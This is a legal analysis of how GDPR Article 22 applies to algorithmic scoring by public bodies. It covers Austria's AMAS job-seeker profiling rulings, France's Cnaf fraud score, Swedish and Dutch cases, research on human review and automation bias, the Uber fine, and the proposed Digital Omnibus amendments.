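
The court did not really address the argument about short interviews. It saw whether advisers would follow the guideline as a matter of AMS's duty to prevent misuse, separate from whether the processing was lawful. This made the case easy for AMS. If only the written procedure counts, an office can satisfy Article 22 by stating in it that a person makes the final decision, whether or not that happens in practice.

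### A legal basis is not yet an authorisation

The regulator appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling before deciding. On 21 December 2023 the court overturned the 2020 judgment, but it agreed with much of what the lower court had said about the legal basis.

The court first rejected the regulator's strongest argument. Austrian law distinguishes between the state acting with official authority and the state acting much as a private organisation would. The court put AMS's counselling in the second category, so the strict requirement in the data protection act did not apply. It did so mainly because the support plan AMS draws up for each person gives them no enforceable right to any particular measure, and AMS cannot cut benefits directly on the basis of the plan. An unemployed person might find this distinction artificial, since the same organisation decides on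 their benefits. It also leaves them with little to appeal against if they do not get a course. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), who examine AMAS under Article 22, count procedural fairness among the rights that such systems put at risk.

The court then held that Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR requires the law to describe the public task clearly, but not each way of processing data for that task. The employment service act set out AMS's tasks and listed the data it could use. Since AMS has to find people jobs and plan their support, job-seekers could foresee that it would use these data to estimate their chances of finding work.

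Processing health data also required an exception under Article 9(2)(g). The court found a substantial public interest in getting people into work. It noted that the only health data AMS used concerned conditions that limited the work a person could do, and that the act bars AMS from disclosing health data to employers.

The regulator had also relied on the Court of Justice's case law on surveillance of phone and internet data, as Mikiver and Siitam do for tax screening. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found the judgment the regulator cited irrelevant, because it concerned data minimisation and the ban did not rest on that principle.

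None of this authorised an automated decision. The court treated the lawfulness of the processing and the prohibition in Article 22 as separate questions, with separate requirements for the law:

| | Legal basis for profiling | Authorisation for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR provision | Article 6(1)(e), plus Article 9(2)(g) for health data | Article 22(2)(b) |
| When AMS needs it | Always | Only if the score counts as an automated decision |
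| What the law must contain | A clear public task, with specific safeguards for health data | Permission for the automated decision, with suitable safeguards |
| Must it cover automation? | No | Yes |
| Result for AMAS | The employment service act was enough | The act contained no such permission |

The court did not fully settle the point in the last row. An authorisation does not have to be an act of parliament, and the lower court had not checked whether some other sufficiently clear rule existed. AMS's guideline would probably not have qualified, because it was only an internal instruction.

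The Austrian standard for profiling is much lower than the Danish one. The Danish regulator thought that profiling job seekers with Asta was intrusive enough to need a clear provision of its own. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that profiling did not raise the requirements of Article 6 or 9, because Article 22 already deals with its special risks. That reasoning works when Article 22 applies, but if a score does not quite count as a decision, an office can use it under a general clause about its tasks, without the protections against error and discrimination that an authorising law would have to contain. The Danish approach covers such cases better, though it also forces parliament to legislate for some fairly harmless tools.

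### Was the score decisive?

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS was profiling. Following SCHUFA, it held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score decisively influenced which client group a person was placed in and so affected that person seriously enough. This could be true even though an adviser made the final decision, since in SCHUFA TeamBank had also made the final decision on the loan. AMS's training and instructions might show that the group did not depend solely on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive.

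The 2020 judgment contained too few facts to settle this. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof wanted to know which other factors advisers would consider, how much these would count, and how advisers were supposed to use the score. It sent the case back and told the lower court to hold an oral hearing.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again and annulled the ban. Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2025), in a newsletter on recent cases, lists the judgment as one on how Article 22 relates to the legal bases in Article 6. PPC Land describes the facts the court relied on:

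- Advisers always interviewed a job seeker before assessing their chances.
- AMS trained advisers to make their own assessment and to consider what AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
- Advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their own assessment differed.
- Once an adviser had corrected a score, AMAS could not overwrite the correction.
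- AMS monitored the corrections so that it could step in if an adviser accepted the scores as a matter of routine.
- Advisers could see an explanation of each classification, and every regional office had an AMAS representative who could check doubtful results.
- Advisers had to record job seekers' disagreements, and an ombudsperson handled complaints.

NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation on AI in public administration, lists many of the same safeguards. It adds that advisers were to treat the score as a second opinion and to take clients' worries about it seriously.

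The court concluded that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive". It rejected the regulator's argument, based on expert reports, that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations. It found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the rules and the monitoring.

Some of these safeguards are better than those in earlier cases. In Poland, advisers had to justify every override in detail, which gave them a reason to leave the computer's profile alone. AMS told its advisers that they sometimes had to disagree with the score. The protection for advisers' corrections also mattered, because AMAS produced new estimates as a spell of unemployment went on, and these could otherwise have undone the corrections.

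### Can written rules show what advisers would do?

The rules are good evidence that advisers could change the result, but weaker evidence that they would have done so, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had asked how much weight the score actually carried. An adviser could interview a woman, explain the score, record her disagreement and then leave her in the low group because of the score. The adviser would have followed every step the guideline required, and the score would still have been decisive.

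The conclusion that the advisers' role was "substantive" also fits the older test of meaningful human involvement better than it fits the SCHUFA test, which depends on how far the score determined the outcome. A list of factors advisers should consider, such as debts and motivation, cannot show how often those factors would have changed a job-seeker's group.

AMS could reply that its plans were the only evidence possible. The regulator had banned AMAS before its general introduction, so there was no national record of corrections to examine. If a plan can never count as evidence, an office could not prove a new system lawful until it had used the system on real people, possibly breaking the law in the process. The regulator's case had the same weakness, because it relied on a prediction that advisers would give in to time pressure.

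These are good reasons to accept written rules when a court reviews a planned system, but they do not justify treating a lack of contrary evidence as reassuring. A court could hardly expect "indications" of routine acceptance from a system that AMS had never introduced nationwide. The GDPR also requires the controller to show that its processing complies with the basic principles, so this lack of evidence should have counted at least partly against AMS.

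The pilot might have filled some of that gap. Austria's social affairs ministry (BMASGK) promised in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that a recognised research institute would observe how AMAS worked in practice and report regularly. Such reports could have shown how often advisers changed a score, in which direction and for whom. PPC Land's account of the judgment mentions the rules and the monitoring system but includes no such figures.

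It would have been better to allow a limited launch in which advisers recorded their own assessment before seeing the score, much as social workers did in the Danish child-protection pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AMAS put 100 people in the low group, and that advisers, before seeing this, had put 60 of them in the medium group. If 50 of those 60 ended up in the low group, the score would have been decisive for half of the 100 people, however careful the interviews were. If only five did, AMS's description of AMAS as a second opinion would be convincing.

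The 2025 judgment should therefore be a precedent mainly for the design of a system, and it does not protect an office whose advisers ignore that design. An office that copied AMS's guideline but gave each adviser ten minutes per client would have a much weaker case.

The rulings also leave the weights for sex and care duties largely unexamined. The authorising law would have needed safeguards against discrimination if AMAS had counted as an automated decision, but the court found that it did not. Equality law might still have limited the use of those weights, but none of the four rulings appears to have been based on it.

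### A victory for a deleted system

The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the regulator could still file an extraordinary one. There appears to be no public record of one by early December 2026. The Datenschutzbehörde's report for 2025 lists none, but it covers only selected cases. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, treats the matter as finally settled.

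By then AMS had no system left to use. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the ban also covered storing the data, so AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, before the ban was due to start and before the court first lifted it. Kopf valued the lost work at about €2.5 million. Eurofound writes that the 2025 judgment supports the "continued use" of AMAS, and PPC Land writes that a voluntary pilot continued during the dispute, but neither statement fits Kopf's account.

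The regulator's order ended the project even though AMS eventually won. A warning about the planned launch would have been less drastic, because AMS could have kept its work while the courts considered the case. But AMS could also have started scoring people in January 2021, almost three years before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that the first judgment in its favour rested on a legal error.

The method remained available after the deletion because the main features of the model were public. The Austrian economic research institute WIFO (2022) rebuilt the profiling for a study of AMS's support and used it to sort people who had been unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into the three groups.

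Kopf ruled out reviving AMAS, saying that too much time had passed and that AMS would probably use AI today instead of regression. The 2025 judgment would only partly help with such a system. AMS could reuse the interviews, the training and the protected corrections, but it would have to show again that its advisers could understand the score well enough to disagree with it.

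## Fraud scores in use and the evidence on human review, 2021 to 2026

The Austrian court that cleared AMAS had to rely mainly on the instructions AMS gave its advisers, because AMS had never introduced the system nationwide. Fraud scores provide evidence from everyday use, because family benefit offices in France, the social insurance agency in Sweden and the student finance agency in the Netherlands spent years using them to choose whom to investigate. Officials carried out the investigations, so Article 22 of the GDPR covers these scores only if being selected seriously affects a person and the score largely determines who is selected.

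### When few people break the rules

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 recipients, of whom 2% are breaking the rules. Its score has a hit rate of 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200 rule-breakers, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it also flags 980 of the 9,800 people following the rules.

| | Breaking the rules | Following the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
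| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 86% of the flagged people are innocent. The office may still find the score useful, because 1,140 random checks would catch only about 23 rule-breakers, compared with 160 using the score.

A larger share of flags is correct if the office looks for something more common. If 18% of recipients were overpaid for any reason, the same two rates give 1,440 correct flags and 820 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds are correct. But many of the correctly flagged people have made an honest mistake.

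### How France scores 13.8 million households

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads the French network of family benefit offices, which pay family allowances, housing aid and income support to 13.8 million households. Every month Cnaf gives each household a score between 0 and 1. Amnesty International (2024), which published an English text of the legal challenge to the system, says the scoring affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

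The score estimates the probability that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Cnaf explains in a note on its newest model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), that it is looking for mistakes in general, not specifically fraud. When inspectors checked a random sample of households, about 18% had an overpayment of this size. The score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, and Cnaf classed 7% of these cases as fraud.

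Cnaf trained the new model on 12,000 files that it had selected at random and then checked. Unlike the training data for Amsterdam's Smart Check, this random sample does not reflect whom officials tend to suspect.

The model is a logistic regression, and Cnaf publishes its weights as odds ratios. The odds of an overpayment are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. Each ratio multiplies those odds. Cnaf uses one version of the model for months before the state began pre-filling people's income declarations, and another for later months:

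| Characteristic of the household | Odds ratio before pre-filling | Odds ratio after pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| More than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a benefit for low-paid workers | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| More than €1,400 a month in benefits overall | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
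| A guardianship body manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose a household with none of the characteristics that change the score has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. Another household has a partner without work, receives between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits, and gets more than €250 of that as *prime d'activité*. In the version for earlier months, Cnaf's odds ratios for these characteristics are 1.3, 1.5 and 2.7. Multiplied together, they make the second household's odds about 5.3 times as high, which gives it a 37% chance.

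Cnaf left out sex, nationality and address, and kept a sensitive characteristic only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. The *prime d'activité*, for example, requires a declaration every three months covering many kinds of income, so people easily make mistakes. But the most complicated benefits are also means-tested, so a model that finds complicated files will find many poor households.

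One variable raises a household's risk score for disputing the state's income data. If a household lowers its pre-filled income by an average of more than €150 a month in at least two quarterly declarations, and the specialist unit has not verified the changes, its risk rises by a factor of 2.9. Minutes published by Cnaf (2025) describe such corrections as rare and usually wrong, but a household that corrects a genuine error also becomes more likely to face a check.

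### Is a check a significant effect?

In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked France's Conseil d'État to annul Cnaf's refusal to abandon the score. Cnaf answered that a check has no significant effect on the recipient. According to La Quadrature du Net's December 2025 brief, *Mémoire en réplique*, the agency wrote that a check simply means people have to answer an inspector's requests.

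The claimants replied that an inspector who visits a home can look at any document there, question the neighbours and even count the toothbrushes in the bathroom. France's ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, largely agreed with them in October 2025. She accepted that checks are legitimate but said they cause worry, intrude on private life and could make recipients feel under suspicion.

Some of Cnaf's checks affect people much more than others. In 2024 its offices carried out 2.5 million checks on documents and 91,000 on-site checks. The score accounted for under 5% of the document checks but 46% of the on-site ones. A request for a missing payslip is hard to compare with a refused loan. A visit in which an inspector looks for signs of an undeclared partner is much more serious, and so is a check that holds up money a family lives on. The Hague court that struck down the SyRI law went further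 and considered even a risk report significant.

Cnaf also argued in January 2026 that only an administrative act can be a decision under the GDPR. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants answer that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law. They are almost certainly right, since SCHUFA is a private company and issues no administrative acts. French data protection law allows some automated administrative decisions, but the claimants argue that Cnaf cannot rely on this permission because calculating a score is not an administrative decision.

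They also argue, less convincingly, that the score must significantly affect who gets checked, because otherwise it would serve no purpose and Cnaf would have no need to process the data. But Article 22 requires a significant effect on the person, and a score can have a large influence on which files an agency chooses and still lead only to minor checks.

### Does the score decide who is checked?

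Cnaf's inspectors work from a list of files in descending order of risk. According to Cnaf, they do not see the scores themselves, and they also consider other information and, for visits, the most efficient route. For the older model, which Cnaf used from late 2019 until the end of 2025, the agency gave the court figures on how many households inspectors had checked within 12 months of a score:

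| Score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

Cnaf emphasises that inspectors did not check 37% of the households with the highest scores. *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a Cnaf ethics working group, cites this figure as a reason to think that checks are not automatic. But the group saw a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision because of the SCHUFA ruling. It noted that inspectors checked nearly every file in the top 1%.

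The 37% is weak evidence of human judgement because it does not show why inspectors did not check those files. Inspectors corrected the score only if they read a file and decided against a check, perhaps because they found nothing suspicious. They may never have got to some of the files. Cnaf also required at least 12 or 18 months between two score-based checks, so some households were probably exempt because of a recent one.

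The claimants' reading of the figures is also incomplete. They point out that the table combines local offices with different cut-offs and does not separate on-site checks from others. Mixing the checks may hide some of the score's influence, but it may also exaggerate that influence, because a household with a high score could have been checked for another reason, such as a mismatch with tax data. Comparing the files with similar ones from an office that did not use the score would be more informative.

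Cnaf plans to track how many files remain unchecked under the new model, by score and by population group. It would learn more if inspectors also recorded why they skipped a file.

### Single parents at the top of the list

The working group's figures show that a ranking can concentrate checks heavily on single parents. About 31% of single-parent households had a large overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Single-parent households accounted for 27% of all large overpayments, which implies that they were about 16% of households (27% × 18% ÷ 31%). Yet under the older model they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1%.

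If inspectors checked only the 138,000 households with the top 1% of scores, a single-parent household would be about five times as likely as any other household to be checked, but only about twice as likely to have a large overpayment.

This gap does not prove that the model overestimates single parents' risk. Because a ranking selects extreme cases, a group whose average risk is only moderately higher can dominate the selection. To find out whether the model overestimates their risk, Cnaf would have to compare single parents with other households that have the same score. But even if the score is equally accurate for both groups, single parents face more of the checks, and 69% of them have no large overpayment.

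Under French discrimination law, if the facts suggest indirect discrimination, the defendant must justify the difference in treatment. Cnaf disputes that organisations can rely on this rule if they do not represent an identified victim. The Défenseure des droits concluded that Cnaf had not shown that its extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. Cnaf replies that a model predicting overpayments of means-tested benefits cannot avoid considering people's economic situation. It adds that random selection would put more pressure on other groups, such as households with no income at all, which its model targets less.

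Cnaf has also dismissed its own statistical study of the groups with high scores as unreliable, which is surprising because the study covered every recipient in 2024.

The working group expected the share of single parents to fall to between 40% and 43% if inspectors checked the top 5% of scores instead of the top 1%. The share would fall only because the checks would extend to another 552,000 households.

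### The French case in 2026

Cnaf published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026, after refusing to release the code of the model in use. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined the case, bringing the total to 25. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so that a ruling would apply across Europe.

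Solidaires, a trade union federation that supports the claimants, said in a statement that the written phase was due to close at the end of January and that a hearing was expected in the spring. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. The claimants have asked the court to consider the new model as well if it rejects their case against the older one.

Cnaf continues to use the score. It reports that its offices detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals include every method of detection, so they do not show how much the score contributed. In 2024, score-based checks uncovered 26% of the frauds.

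### Sweden's score for parents of sick children

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to select claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of claims from 2017. They compared about 1,000 people the agency had selected at random with about 5,000 the model had selected.

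The random group made the analysis possible because it showed how common mistakes were in each part of the population, which nobody can work out from cases a model has chosen. The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The data came from a single year, so the analysis could not show how the system performed later.

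The Swedish supervisory authority opened an inquiry. The agency appears to have withdrawn the system in 2025, before any ruling on whether selecting someone for a check falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### DUO and the students who lived near their parents

The Dutch student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a much simpler score. Dutch students could receive a larger grant if they lived away from their parents, and from 2010 to 2023 DUO used the score to find those who were still living at home. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), vocational students, younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got higher scores. The score used fixed rules and did not learn from data. An authorised official made the final decision on whom to visit.

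Students with a non-European migration background scored higher on the three criteria, although origin was not one of them. DUO stopped using the model in June 2023 after reporting by the news programme *NOS op 3* and the journalism platform Investico. The minister apologised for indirect discrimination, according to a debate published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

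DUO needed outside data to test its score for discrimination. The auditing organisation Algorithm Audit had called the profile simple and effective in *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, before it could examine students' origins. It then obtained figures on origin from Statistics Netherlands. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* describes separate measurements for the score, the officials' manual selection, home visits that found no misuse, proven misuse and successful objections. Measuring each step separately can show whether officials reduced or worsened a disparity that the score had created.

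In a separate investigation, the accountancy firm PwC found that DUO had not substantiated or properly maintained parts of the model, and that the selection process as a whole had been indirectly discriminatory, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer. Officials took part in that process, but their involvement did not prevent the discrimination. According to the same answer, this does not mean that anyone at DUO deliberately targeted particular groups.

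DUO's own research showed that type of education should never have been a criterion in the model. The government explained in another answer published by the Tweede Kamer that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify treating students differently. A score can therefore find more misuse than chance would and still include a criterion that disadvantages some people for no good reason.

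The Dutch Data Protection Authority also found DUO's use of the score discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to the IT news site Computable. Amnesty International used the case in *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) to call for strict regulation of risk profiling by public bodies.

A student had meanwhile won in court. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the education ministry, reports that the Overijssel district court ruled on 29 October 2024 that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process was discriminatory, and that DUO could not use the evidence in that case. The government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

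The Overijssel ruling weakens the argument that a human investigation makes the selection harmless. DUO had gathered evidence about the individual student, but the court still treated the reason for selecting that student as relevant. The court's ruling and the regulator's finding were both based on discrimination, not on Article 22.

### What officials do with scores at work

The best-known figure on overrides comes from Poland's job-seeker profiles. Panoptykon reported that job centre staff changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases.

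The low override rate may mean that the tool was rarely wrong, but it also limits how many errors staff can have corrected. If, hypothetically, 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, staff left at least 88% of those errors uncorrected, even if every change they made was right. Nobody appears to have measured the real error rate. Staff also had to justify each change in detail, so the few overrides may reflect that extra work as much as trust in the tool.

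In Portugal, Zejnilović and colleagues (2020) studied job counsellors who received a score for each client's risk of long-term unemployment. They used several methods to examine whether the score detached counsellors from the decision or left them attached to it, and found that neither description was enough. Such research can explain why counsellors accept a score, which override rates alone cannot, but it is less suited to measuring how many clients would have been treated differently without the score.

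The fraud score seems to influence French inspectors even after a case has been selected. In a study commissioned by Cnaf, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to treat a file's selection as a presumption of fraud and to steer their investigation accordingly. La Quadrature du Net quotes one employee who said inspectors felt that if they had been sent, there must be something to find. This evidence comes from observations and interviews, so it cannot show how often such pressure leads to a wrong result.

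De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging results at an American child-protection hotline, where a technical fault had caused the computer to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could notice that a score did not fit the case because they had information from the call and from official records.

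An advantage of this study is that the researchers knew which scores were wrong and did not have to guess from the rate of disagreement. But its result may not apply to an inspector who sees only a ranked list. Recognising a wrong score requires information from outside the model, and an inspector deciding which of several hundred files to open first may have very little.

### What experiments can add

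In an experiment, researchers can give people the same case with different advice, which a public office can rarely do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. They tested for automation bias, which is relying too much on a computer's advice despite warning signs, and selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

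The first experiment had 605 participants, who were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more often when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from a computer or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's influence from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

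These results are evidence against the idea that people trust computers blindly. They are less reassuring about human review, because a caseworker can also follow a human expert too readily. Participants also made only one decision, on paper, with no queue of cases and no manager who might ask why they had departed from the score.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger test of human oversight in 2025. About 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when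 to override the system.

The Joint Research Centre's figures do not apply directly to a public office, because a benefits official has different duties from a bank employee, including the duty to treat people equally. But anyone who sees one application at a time, as the Centre's participants did, cannot easily tell that a system treats women worse, because the pattern appears only across many cases. DUO's officials also saw cases one at a time, and it took data on thousands of students to establish the discrimination.

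Individual review and statistical monitoring catch different errors. A caseworker may notice that a student's address is wrong or that a mother's payslip is missing. If the model flags one group too often, an auditor may notice, but an office that relies only on caseworkers is likely to miss it, however conscientious they are.

### The Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority issued guidance in 2025 on making human intervention meaningful. It covers the software's design, the working process and the organisation's management, as well as the employee who signs the decision. Under the guidance, that employee needs the authority, knowledge and time to depart from the computer's result, and a screen that presents the relevant information clearly. This builds on the Article 29 Working Party's test and fits the field evidence, in which paperwork and the order of a list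 seem to matter. The guidance sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement with the computer.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber, in its largest case on automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

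The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted to the French regulator. The Ligue is also one of the claimants against Cnaf.

The regulator considered human review missing because nobody assessed a case before the driver lost access to work. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Letting drivers complain afterwards would not have met that standard or the Working Party's.

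An earlier Dutch case against Uber is more useful for judging superficial review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed their cases, but the court found the employees' involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. A benefits office whose staff approve flagged cases without really examining them would face the same objection.

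Rijo calculates that the 2026 fine against Uber was about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover. A ministry has no turnover in this sense, so the size of the fine gives little indication of what a public body might have to pay.

The reasoning in the Uber decision would still apply if a benefits office automatically suspended payments whenever a fraud score crossed a threshold, because claimants would lose income before anyone had looked at their case, as Uber's drivers did. Cnaf's inspectors choose files from a ranked list before they begin a check, so the decision does not settle whether their choice counts as meaningful human involvement.

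## The proposed rewriting of Article 22 and the AI Act's parallel rules, 2025 to 2026

These courts and regulators all applied Article 22 of the GDPR in its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not adopted one by early December, so the original wording still applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds separate rules for some government scores, and most of those rules will take effect in December 2027.

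### From a right to a conditional permission

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects in one paragraph and lists three exceptions in the next. The Commission wanted to merge the two paragraphs. Under its text, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision with serious effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

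Little would change for a benefits office that refuses claims by computer, because it depends mainly on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission left unchanged. The new wording would help claimants in one respect, because "only where" makes clear that an office may not issue automated refusals and wait for people to object. The Court of Justice had to settle that point by interpretation in the SCHUFA case. The Commission also kept the words "decision" and "solely", so the Court's ruling that a score can itself be a decision should still apply.

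The Commission's text would widen the contract exception by letting a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Austrian electricity supplier won on necessity partly because checking every application by hand would have taken too many extra staff. Under the new text, the staff needed for manual checks would hardly matter. Among public bodies, the change would mainly help those that deal with people through contracts, such as a municipal housing company that scores prospective tenants.

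*The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes the proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. That is a fair description for companies. For public bodies, the risk depends mostly on how judges would read the new article. The Court of Justice interprets exceptions to the GDPR's protections narrowly, but it might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously. The Commission also replaced paragraphs 1 and 2 with a single paragraph but, apparently by mistake, left references to paragraph 2 in paragraphs 3 and 4, which cover safeguards and sensitive data.

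### The Council keeps the right

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, worked through five compromise texts between January and June 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the February text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

In April the Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, explained its second text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It said it had preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and Article 22's "rights-based nature". Lawyers had argued for years about whether the article is a prohibition or a right, and the presidency evidently considered it both. Recital 38 kept the Commission's point about contracts, so a company could still automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

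| | Current Article 22 | Commission, November 2025 | Council drafts, April and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic form | A right, with exceptions | A permission, with conditions | A right, with exceptions |
| Decision necessary for a contract | Allowed | Allowed even if a human could decide | Same clarification in Recital 38 |
| Decision authorised by law | Allowed with suitable safeguards | No change | No change to this principle |

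The June text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was a draft negotiating mandate. Its version of Recital 38 again began with the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Governments did not agree on the package until 21 October, under the Irish presidency, which announced the agreement in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

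The October position (ST 14756/26) probably kept the June approach to Article 22. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists the position's main GDPR amendments and mentions none to Article 22. This is only indirect evidence, and governments had changed their minds on other points since the spring. For example, the October text restored a clause on AI that the presidency had deleted in April.

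### What would count as research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. The Commission proposed a definition covering "any research which can also support innovation". Researchers would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, follow the ethical standards of their field, and aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing. They could also pursue a commercial interest.

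The February draft contained no definition. In April the presidency proposed one of its own, drawing on the EDPB's new guidelines for research. The three versions differ most on independence:

| Requirement | EDPB guidelines | Commission | Presidency, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic method | Yes | In a recital only | Yes |
| Ethical standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable results | Yes | In a recital only | Yes |
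| Independent researchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benefit to society | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the Commission's definition, an employment office whose own analysts build an unpublished model could argue that it was applying known statistical methods in a novel way for the public good. Under the April definition, the office would face the same difficulty over independence as it does under the EDPB's guidelines.

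Under Recital 29 of the February draft, the classification of processing as research "should not rely solely on the declaration of the controller". This would have been another ground for questioning Trento's description of its surveillance projects as research.

The October position seems to include a definition of scientific research, since in November Science Europe welcomed the Council's progress on one. The association wants the definition to depend on how research is done, not on whether it might lead to innovation. It also wants the definition to cover reproducibility studies, which repeat earlier work to check it. Including them could matter to people who audit government scores, because recalculating an agency's results may neither produce new scientific knowledge nor apply existing knowledge in a novel way.

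In *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, Wyber (2026) expects the definition to have effects well beyond data protection. EU copyright law, for example, has exceptions for research but does not define the term either.

### Reusing files for research

The proposed rule on reuse would exempt researchers from the usual compatibility test in Article 6(4), as the current rule already does. Article 5(1)(b) currently treats further processing for research as "not incompatible" with the original purpose. The Commission would call it compatible, "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)".

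The February draft removed the reference to Article 6(4) and made the need for safeguards more explicit. The April draft restored the reference to make clear that researchers need no additional test. The greater danger is a loose definition of research, because an office could then invoke the reuse rule to develop a scoring model from its clients' files.

A proposed Article 13(5) would make more practical difference. An office that collected data directly from its clients must currently tell them before using the data for a new purpose, even if finding their addresses would take a lot of work. The Commission proposes to waive this duty for the office's own research if informing everyone would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the study. The office would have to publish the information instead, perhaps on its website.

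### Smaller amendments that affect government scores

The Commission would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Read literally, this could cover a job seeker who asks for her score to appeal against being refused a course. The February draft instead required the controller to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention.

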